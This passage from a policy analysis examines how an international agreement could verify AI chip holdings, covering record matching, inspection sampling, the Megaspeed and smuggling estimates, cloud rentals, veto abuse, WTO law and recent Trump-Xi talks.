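| The buyer deceives both about its plans | 1,000 chips | 1,000 chips | No gap |

A gap between the two sides' records proves that one is wrong but not which one, and many gaps have innocent causes, as chemical weapons inspectors have found. A government that knows the other side is reporting honestly has little reason to try hiding a shipment on its own. It would look for a partner or a smuggler instead, so years of matching records would be weaker evidence of good behaviour than they seem.

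Officials also miss diverted shipments by accident. Suppose American and Brazilian officials each miss 20% of them. If the two governments' mistakes are unrelated, both would miss the same shipment 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20), compared with 20% for one government alone.

In practice the mistakes would often be related, because both governments may rely on the same forged invoice or the same freight company. Suppose that in half of cases they share the same fate, so that if one misses the shipment the other does too. In the other half their mistakes are independent:

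chance that both miss = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

The second government now catches only 40% of what the first misses, which cuts the share that escapes from 20% to 12%. An independent one would have caught 80% of the misses.

Shared mistakes also make repeat offenders harder to catch. If the two governments' mistakes were independent, a smuggler would get five shipments in a row past both about once in ten million attempts. But a smuggler with a convincing shell company can use it every time, and once both governments have accepted its papers, the fifth shipment is hardly riskier than the second. The two governments should therefore use different evidence. For example, if American officials work from Nvidia's sales records, Brazilian officials should physically inspect the shipments.

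If two governments agree to hide a transfer, neither record will show it, however careful their officials are. Allies might do this to hide a joint build-up, and an exporting government that earns money from chip sales might do it to help a customer exceed its limit.

The best protection against such a deal is a record that neither government controls. If chipmakers report making 1,000,000 chips and the registry accounts for only 980,000, 20,000 are missing, whatever the two governments have reported. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor AI chip production. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors can easily tell AI chips from the phone chips made with the same process. This check would expose a secret deal between the United States and Brazil, because TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan. It would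 fail if the state where the chips are made were part of the deal.

### Why 299 chips are enough

Inspectors can catch some of what the records miss by looking for the chips. Suppose 1% of a large stock of registered chips is no longer where the registry places it. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 99% chance of finding it in place. For n chips, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so:

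chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a 95% chance, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1, so the inspector needs to check 299 chips. If p is the share of chips missing and c is the chance of detection that the inspector wants, the general formula is:

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector would need to check a random sample of about 3 ÷ p chips, where p is the share missing and is small. The exact number is 59 if 5% are missing and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

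The number of chips inspectors must check to notice that a given share is missing hardly depends on the size of the stock. Checking 299 chips works about equally well for noticing a 1% loss from a stock of 20,000 or 2 million, but that loss is 200 chips in the first case and 20,000 in the second. Using the same sample size for every country therefore favours those with large stocks. To have the same chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips among 2 million, inspectors would have to check about 6,000. An agreement should set the sample size according to how many missing chips it can tolerate.

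The inspector must also choose each chip separately, because thieves usually take whole servers. Checking 38 servers with eight chips each would cover 304 chips, but if 1% of the servers were missing, the inspector would have only a 32% chance of finding at least one missing server.

The formula assumes that inspectors can see any chip they pick. If a fifth of the chips were at military sites closed to inspectors, the owner could list every missing chip as being at one of those sites, and inspectors would detect none of them. The formula also assumes that nobody can change the list after inspectors choose their sample, or move chips between buildings before inspectors arrive.

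A reliable list may not be available. IAPS notes that the export filings BIS holds show total shipments over time, not the current stock at a site. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres with a special trusted status. The serial numbers must also be accurate, unlike those on the replica servers in the Super Micro case.

A single gap could come from a clerical error rather than cheating. If clerical errors meant that records listed the wrong location for 0.2% of an honest owner's chips, a sample of 299 would include at least one gap 45% of the time. Inspectors would have to follow up each gap and compare the total with the expected error rate.

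Even a perfect sample covers only chips on the list. A country could pass every inspection while running an unregistered data centre next door.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, mostly from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It was formerly part of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. That left about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for.

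Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and the chips had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the warehouses held enough chips to account for the gap. In mid-December 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), the company said it had identified "substantially" all the products. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules.

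The inspection figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres, though more than half of the imports were Blackwells. But if Nvidia catalogued 86,000 chips and fewer than 68,000 of the imports were older models, at least 18,000 of the catalogued chips must have been Blackwells. The count of 86,000 may have come later or included chips in warehouses.

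Transfer matching would probably not have revealed a discrepancy, because the sellers had presumably recorded the sales, and customs officers in Malaysia and Indonesia had recorded the arrivals. The discrepancy appeared only when people compared the customs records with a count of machines in buildings. An import certificate would have helped if it had named a data centre and somebody had checked that the building had room for the chips.

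The case also moved slowly. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said jointly that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. By then Megaspeed had already bought most of its chips, many of them in the six weeks before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May. Customs records show another batch of Blackwells arriving that November. If the records are right, Nvidia's list did not stop every delivery, perhaps because other companies build and sell the servers.

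It is also unclear who controls Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. On 25 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them any goods covered by American export rules and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had taken place. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that two weeks before the listing, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census would be a full physical count, which two years of investigation had not made public.

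### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimated smuggling into China from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then discounted chips that might never have reached China and scaled up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate was 530,000.

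For its other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it arrived at 700,000. Combining the two methods produced a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

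The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips investigators detect. Epoch assumed about a quarter, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

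The allegations are also concentrated in two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company and that most of these went on to China. The indictment gives a figure, $510 million, for only some of the servers that arrived. For Megaspeed, Epoch allowed for the possibility that no chips reached China. If the law firm's census finds the missing 50,000 chips, the supply-end estimate will need to come down.

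Other estimates are broadly similar. A June 2025 study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

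Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also gives a real example of matching transfer records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. For example, Malaysia may have recorded some servers as exports to Hong Kong or Singapore that China recorded as imports from Malaysia.

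If Epoch's reading is right, the importing state's record showed what the exporting state's record had missed. This worked because selling these chips is legal inside China, so Chinese importers had little reason to hide the servers. Under an agreement that limited China's computing power, importers and officials would have a reason to hide them, and the importing state's record might disappear.

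Public records reveal few individual smugglers. C4ADS searched trade data for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 that had gone through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures. C4ADS also searched about six months of Chinese government procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, often hidden inside much larger contracts. It says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

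False paperwork can also make every record agree. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server company, on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user documents. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing that chips report their location over mobile networks, notes that in such cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over another 917 servers, which would hold more than 7,000 chips at eight per server.

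### Chips that never cross a border

A chip that China makes and installs at home needs no export licence or import certificate. Only the Chinese government can record it, so there is no second record to match against.

These chips are still a small share of the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

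For verification, however, the relevant comparison is between Huawei's output and China's recorded imports. Huawei would make up to 400,000 H100-equivalents for every ten million that Nvidia makes in 2026. By November China had probably let in only a few tens of thousands of H200s, each equal to one H100 in speed. Each time Beijing turns away a foreign chip in favour of a domestic one, it adds to this imbalance by replacing computing power that two governments can check with computing power that only China can check.

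An inspectorate would have to count these chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which six include tracking of chip production but only three include factory inspections. They consider secret factories for the most advanced chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity. Older and simpler designs would be easier to make in secret, so this judgement depends on the agreement covering only powerful chips. Scher and colleagues suggest banning all production of new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling both proved infeasible.

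### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gets the computing power without importing anything. Megaspeed leased capacity to Alibaba this way at many of its sites, and American rules generally allowed such leases at the time. Epoch's estimate of smuggling excludes them.

Companies could rent a very large amount of computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to firms that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and excluding the computing power reserved for the leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million that anyone could in principle rent. Chinese customers surely use only part of that maximum, but just 5% would be 450,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of Epoch's central estimate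 for all smuggling.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted these rentals in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

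"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources and workloads as one system. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must then apply for a licence.

The rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add other countries to the list.

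Both requirements took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. This exemption will be hard to check, because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre cannot tell whether they are used to recommend videos or to train a language model. A company that does both could say its rented chips are for recommendations.

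A Chinese company could also get around the size limit by renting 750 chips from each of a hundred unconnected data centres, for 75,000 in all. It would find it difficult to train one large model across them, but not to run finished models for customers. The rule controls exports to foreign data centres, so it also does not appear to cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

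The new licences will give BIS a record of who uses the chips, which neither an ordinary export licence nor an import certificate requires. The host country has no say in whether a licence is granted, but it has a reason to help, because BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy. China's government may not learn what computing power its companies rent, so an agreement that limited computing power by user would need the companies that rent it out to report to an inspectorate.

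### One country's account

The table adds up these sources for an invented country, in thousands of H100-equivalents. Both governments have recorded its lawful imports. Home production grows across the three columns, while imports, smuggling and rented capacity stay the same.

| Source | Little home production | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched imports | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Smuggled chips | 150 | 150 | 150 |
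| Home production | 150 | 650 | 2,150 |
| Rented abroad | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total available | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Matched imports as a share of the total | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The smuggled chips in the table are those that the exporting state's record alone fails to reveal. If a second record from the importing state exposed 40% of them, as in the example of the two governments that share half their mistakes, it would reveal another 60,000 H100-equivalents. The 40% figure is generous, since many smugglers avoid both records. Those 60,000 make up 6% of the total in the first column but only 2% in the last. The importing state's officials do equally good work in both cases, but in the last, the other parties learn less from it about how much computing power the country has.

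The account also depends on what the agreement limits. The 200,000 chips that this country rents abroad belong in the host countries' accounts if the agreement limits the chips on each country's territory, but in this country's account if it limits what each country's companies can use. Counting them in both places would inflate the world total, so the registry should record each chip once, by location, and list its users separately.

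Different evidence would help with each missing part. To find smuggled chips, inspectors could compare trade statistics from countries on the usual routes, as Epoch did for Malaysia, and trace the serial numbers of any chips that turn up for sale or repair. Location checks would reveal some diverted chips, but only if the new owners let the chips report their location. Bank records could also help by showing where a shell company got the money to buy $100 million of servers. Only two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence.

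To check domestic chip production, the inspectorate would need staff in the factories and records from the factories' suppliers. Memory records are a good place to start, since advanced accelerators need high-bandwidth memory and few firms make it. If a country bought or made enough memory for 500,000 accelerators but declared only 300,000 accelerators, it would have to explain the difference. This check becomes less reliable as a country learns to make its own memory, because the same government would then control both figures.

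For rented computing power, the evidence has to come from data centres' customer accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without some form of customer identification. IAPS proposes audits that compare the capacity a cloud company has given each customer with the company's records, and rates them as moderately effective but novel. An auditor can see that a customer used 5,000 chips for a month, but finding out that a Singaporean customer was acting for a company in Beijing requires investigating who owns the customer. That question remains open about Megaspeed.

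Chips that were already hidden when the agreement began would be the hardest to find. Epoch traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Inspectors can use satellites and electricity records to find large sites, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. In principle, inspectors would have to search only once, at the start, if every new chip then went to a monitored site. But they would have to keep searching if smuggling continued at anything like the rate Epoch estimates for 2025.

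## Why would each state agree, and how could it abuse its veto?

A government that joined an agreement requiring two approvals would give up some control it now holds alone. A supplying state would have to wait for another government's certificate, and an importing state would have to record its purchases where rivals could check them. The benefits to each state would depend on whether it sells chips, buys them, makes its own or mostly passes them on.

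### Sellers, buyers and ports

The United States would mainly gain evidence. BIS would learn from delivery confirmations how many of the chips it licensed had arrived, and the agreement would require the importing government to look for missing ones. The United States would lose sales whenever the importer refused a shipment, although Nvidia already loses those sales in China. It would also have less freedom to use licences as bargaining tools.

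China is a large importer with its own chip industry, and a treaty veto would add little to what it can already do at its border. American shipping records would be more useful, since they would help Beijing catch buyers who evade the NDRC. Beijing would probably most value a promise that Washington would license any order within China's limit. In exchange, it would have to let others count the chips China makes. If Beijing expects to make enough of its own chips in a few years, it has a reason to wait, since it will need the promise less by then.

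An importer without a chip industry, such as Brazil, needs a reliable supply of chips more than a veto. It could still use the veto to keep a data centre off a weak power grid, or to gain a role in inspections that would otherwise involve only the US government and a company. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British firm that plans to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300 chips. Under the American draft rule withdrawn in March 2026, US officials could have scrutinised every site Nscale used in Europe.

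Brazil would need trained inspectors and would take some of the blame if chips went missing. Refusing a shipment would give it little bargaining power, because Nvidia could sell the chips to another buyer. A refusal would therefore send 20,000 chips to another country without reducing the world total, unless the agreement also limited production.

Transit hubs such as Singapore earn money by moving goods quickly, and having to approve every passing shipment would slow them down. But it would also give them some protection from blame, which matters more since BIS's November warning to countries that tolerate evasion. A hub may, however, handle only the invoice for a sale. Nvidia billed about 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers in Singapore and shipped less than 2% there. Receiving a copy of the documents, as transit countries already do for narcotics shipments, would suit a hub better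 than a veto and would prevent it from holding up trade between two other states.

### "They would have signed anyway"

The strongest objection to a second key is that it produces no information:

1. An importing state that wants chips will approve every order, whether or not it intends to keep the agreement.
2. An importing state that refuses an order may be protecting its chipmakers, punishing the supplier or buying elsewhere.
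3. Honest and dishonest states therefore give the same answers.
4. Nobody can use those answers to tell which kind of state they are dealing with, so an export licence alone would do as well.

Suppose an honest state and a cheating state would each approve 95% of orders. An observer who thinks a state is equally likely to be either one would have no reason to change that estimate after seeing it approve or refuse an order.

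The objection is right about the decision, but the approval document is still useful because, under an agreed limit, it is a signed statement that uses up some of the importer's own quota. Suppose Brazil may hold 200,000 chips, has signed for exactly that many, and inspectors find 230,000. If the only records were American export licences, Brazil could say that Washington had inflated the figures or that the extra chips had gone on to Argentina. It can't make either claim about deliveries it confirmed itself, with serial numbers and addresses. It can only claim that 30,000 chips entered without its knowledge, which inspectors can investigate by tracing those chips.

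Brazil has no reason to admit receiving more chips than it got, so the total in its delivery confirmations is believable as a minimum. Courts likewise often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person making it.

The reply works only if the limit is tight. If Brazil wanted only 100,000 chips, it would lose nothing by signing for them. Brazil must also be unable to raise its own limit, as governments can with their narcotics estimates. Every supplier has to insist on the certificate, because otherwise Brazil could sign for American chips up to the limit and buy Huawei's without signing. Somebody also has to count the chips in the buildings.

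Exposure also has to hurt. A state that cares only about costs and benefits will cheat if:

value of the extra chips > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If H200s cost $38,000 each, 10,000 extra chips are worth $380 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, getting caught has to cost the state more than $1.9 billion to deter it. If signed records raise the chance to 50%, the threshold falls to $760 million. A government that wants the chips for military reasons would value them above the market price, so deterring it would take larger sums.

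The H200 approvals meet none of these conditions. China has accepted no limit for the NDRC's decisions to count against, and no other government sees those decisions. The objection therefore holds fully for the existing case. Under a tight limit that all suppliers enforced, the reply would work for lawful imports. Refusals would still be uninformative unless the importer refused because it had reached its limit.

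### Malbec for Porsches

Argentina showed in the early 2010s how much a government can extract in return for import approval. Officials told companies to match their imports with exports, invest locally or buy more local parts. Porsche's importer agreed to export Malbec wine, and BMW agreed to export rice. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against Argentina in 2015. Most of the demands were unwritten, so the judges had to piece them together from officials' remarks, company letters and press reports.

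Suppliers can demand concessions too, as Washington did with its 25% charge on H200s. That charge may have made Beijing less willing to approve the chips. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the extra handling required by the charge had raised fears in Beijing of security risks. China also has leverage as a supplier of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It restricted exports in response to American tariffs, and Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels" in September 2026.

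The remedy for such demands is a fixed list of permitted grounds for refusal. The list would exclude money, investment and unrelated purchases. Companies would need a confidential way to complain, because few will publicly accuse the officials who decide whether to approve their next order.

Using the veto to protect home chipmakers is harder to forbid. In July 2026 Beijing planned to make companies explain why they needed an H200 rather than a Chinese chip (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). No large state is likely to sign an agreement that forbids refusals on grounds of national policy. The agreement could instead trigger a review when a government refused more than, say, a tenth of orders in a year on those grounds. If homemade chips counted against the same limit as imported ones, a state could still favour its own industry but would gain no extra computing power by doing so.

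A government can also use its approval to favor some of its own companies over others. In July, Beijing told a few companies to expect H200s and left their competitors waiting. Publishing the approval criteria would help prevent such favoritism, and so would reserving a share for new buyers, which WTO rules on import licensing already encourage. An auction would leave officials the least discretion, but the richest cloud companies would win it, so universities and small firms would need a reserved share too.

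The easiest way to abuse the veto is to delay, because an official who hasn't made a decision doesn't have to give a reason. In 1988 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty the WTO now administers, found that Japan had illegally restricted semiconductor exports by taking up to three months to issue licences. WTO rules now allow 30 days for applications that officials handle in order of arrival, and 60 days if they consider them together. If a chip has a useful life of four years, a 60-day delay uses up about 4% of it, and a six-month delay uses up 12.5%. If silence counted as refusal, as suggested earlier, an application still unanswered at the deadline would become a recorded refusal that the buyer could appeal.

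The WTO rules also entitle a rejected applicant to request the reasons and to appeal, but the appeal follows the importing country's own procedures. An international panel would be more independent. It could rule that a refusal broke the agreement and allow the other side a proportionate response, though it could not realistically order China to admit chips. The parties would have to prevent each other from blocking appointments to the panel. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. To avoid this, the parties could let an outsider, such as the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, appoint someone to any seat left empty for too long.

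### Who would get the computing power?

Poorer states could fairly suspect that the agreement was a way for the United States and China to divide the world's computing power between them. A veto over imports would not protect a country that nobody would sell to, or one with a tiny quota. How poorer states fare would depend almost entirely on how the parties set the limits. The table divides an invented world limit of 20 million H100-equivalents in four ways, using approximate population and economic figures for 2025.

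| Rule for dividing 20 million | United States | China | Brazil | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per country | 0.1 million | 0.1 million | 0.1 million | 0.1 million |
| Equal share per person | 0.8 million | 3.4 million | 0.5 million | 0.6 million |
| By size of economy | 5.2 million | 3.3 million | 0.4 million | 0.04 million |
| By present computing power | 15 million | 3 million | Very little | Very little |

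The last row uses a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The Diffusion Rule is a precedent for equal shares per country, since it would have given India the same quota as Iceland.

The United States would not accept equal shares per person, because it would have to scrap or move more than 14 million H100-equivalents. Nigeria would have little reason to accept a freeze at present levels. A likely compromise is a limit close to present holdings for the largest states and a guaranteed minimum, rising over time, for all other states.

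Poorer states could also lease their unused quota to others for a year at a time. They would earn money without giving up the quota permanently, but computing power would stay concentrated where it is now. Even a generous territorial quota might do little for local users, because a foreign cloud company could fill a Nigerian data centre and serve customers in California. Nigeria could make its approval depend on reserving some capacity for Nigerians. Since this would be demanding a concession in return for approval, the agreement would have to explicitly allow poorer states to do it.

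Excluding poorer states would be unfair and would also weaken verification. A government with no quota has no certificates to issue and little reason to search for smuggled chips, and it might welcome an owner who wanted to hide a data centre. Poorer states therefore have some bargaining power, though less than states that make the chips.

### Is an import approval legal?

Article XI of GATT forbids governments from restricting imports or exports by any means other than duties, taxes and similar charges. It expressly covers restrictions "made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". Governments may still require a licence if every applicant gets one automatically, for example to collect statistics. WTO panels have treated licences as restrictions when officials can refuse them at their discretion, as in a 1999 case against India.

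Automatic approval complies with Article XI but gives the importing state no veto, so a state that wants the power to refuse shipments needs an exception. The same is true of American export licences, because the article also covers exports.

In its accession protocol, China also promised when it joined the WTO in 2001 not to make import approval depend on whether competing domestic suppliers exist, or on conditions such as local content and technology transfer. Asking companies why they can't use a Chinese chip instead is hard to reconcile with that promise. But it would be awkward for the United States to complain, because when China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States answered that the organisation was the wrong place to discuss national security.

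Both governments would probably rely on the exception in Article XXI. It lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include directly or indirectly supplying a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each state alone decides whether the exception applies.

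A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on goods crossing Russia from Ukraine. It held that judges must decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. If one does, the state has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure could plausibly serve the stated interest. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 were clearly an emergency. In December 2022, other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency that could justify them. The United States appealed, and since the Appellate Body can't sit, the rulings never became binding.

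No panel has applied the exception to AI chips. A government would have a fairly good case under the clause on military supply if it refused accelerators bound for a military laboratory, but a much weaker one if it refused them in order to help its own chipmakers.

The parties could avoid the question by asking the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 its members granted one for the Kimberley Process, which requires certificates for rough diamonds and bans trade with countries outside the scheme. An AI agreement could get a similar waiver, but WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a single member could block it. Alternatively, the parties could seek a Security Council resolution requiring the approvals, because Article XXI also covers obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. Complaints are more likely to come from states left out of the agreement than from its parties,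 which would have little reason to sue one another.

### What Trump and Xi put in writing

The United States and China have not negotiated anything like this. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Their Washington meeting on 24 September produced two written commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of the eight items mentions chips or verification. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the American fact sheet in detail, including its passages on coal and rare earths, but reports nothing in it about chips. The White House announced that both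 leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI.

The fact sheet did not define "incident", and according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Governments could in principle use such a channel to report a missing shipment of chips. They already exchange notices about drug precursors, and Xinhua's list includes joint American and Chinese cases against traffickers in those chemicals. But Washington had proposed something narrower, alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

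Both governments also described their aims in ways that leave little room for inspectors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Xi was probably objecting to export controls, but the same argument could be used against inspections, since verification is also a way of guarding against each other.

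Xi and Trump added little in writing when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship and that Xi called for AI to be kept under human control. It did not mention chips, verification or a session of the AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how that would work.

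Bessent also talked about chips in the same interview, but did not say that the leaders had discussed them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's efforts to build its own chips. The new American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting.

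Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls, and that an easy deal could build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. With that deadline so close, they are more likely to bargain over chips there than to discuss counting them.
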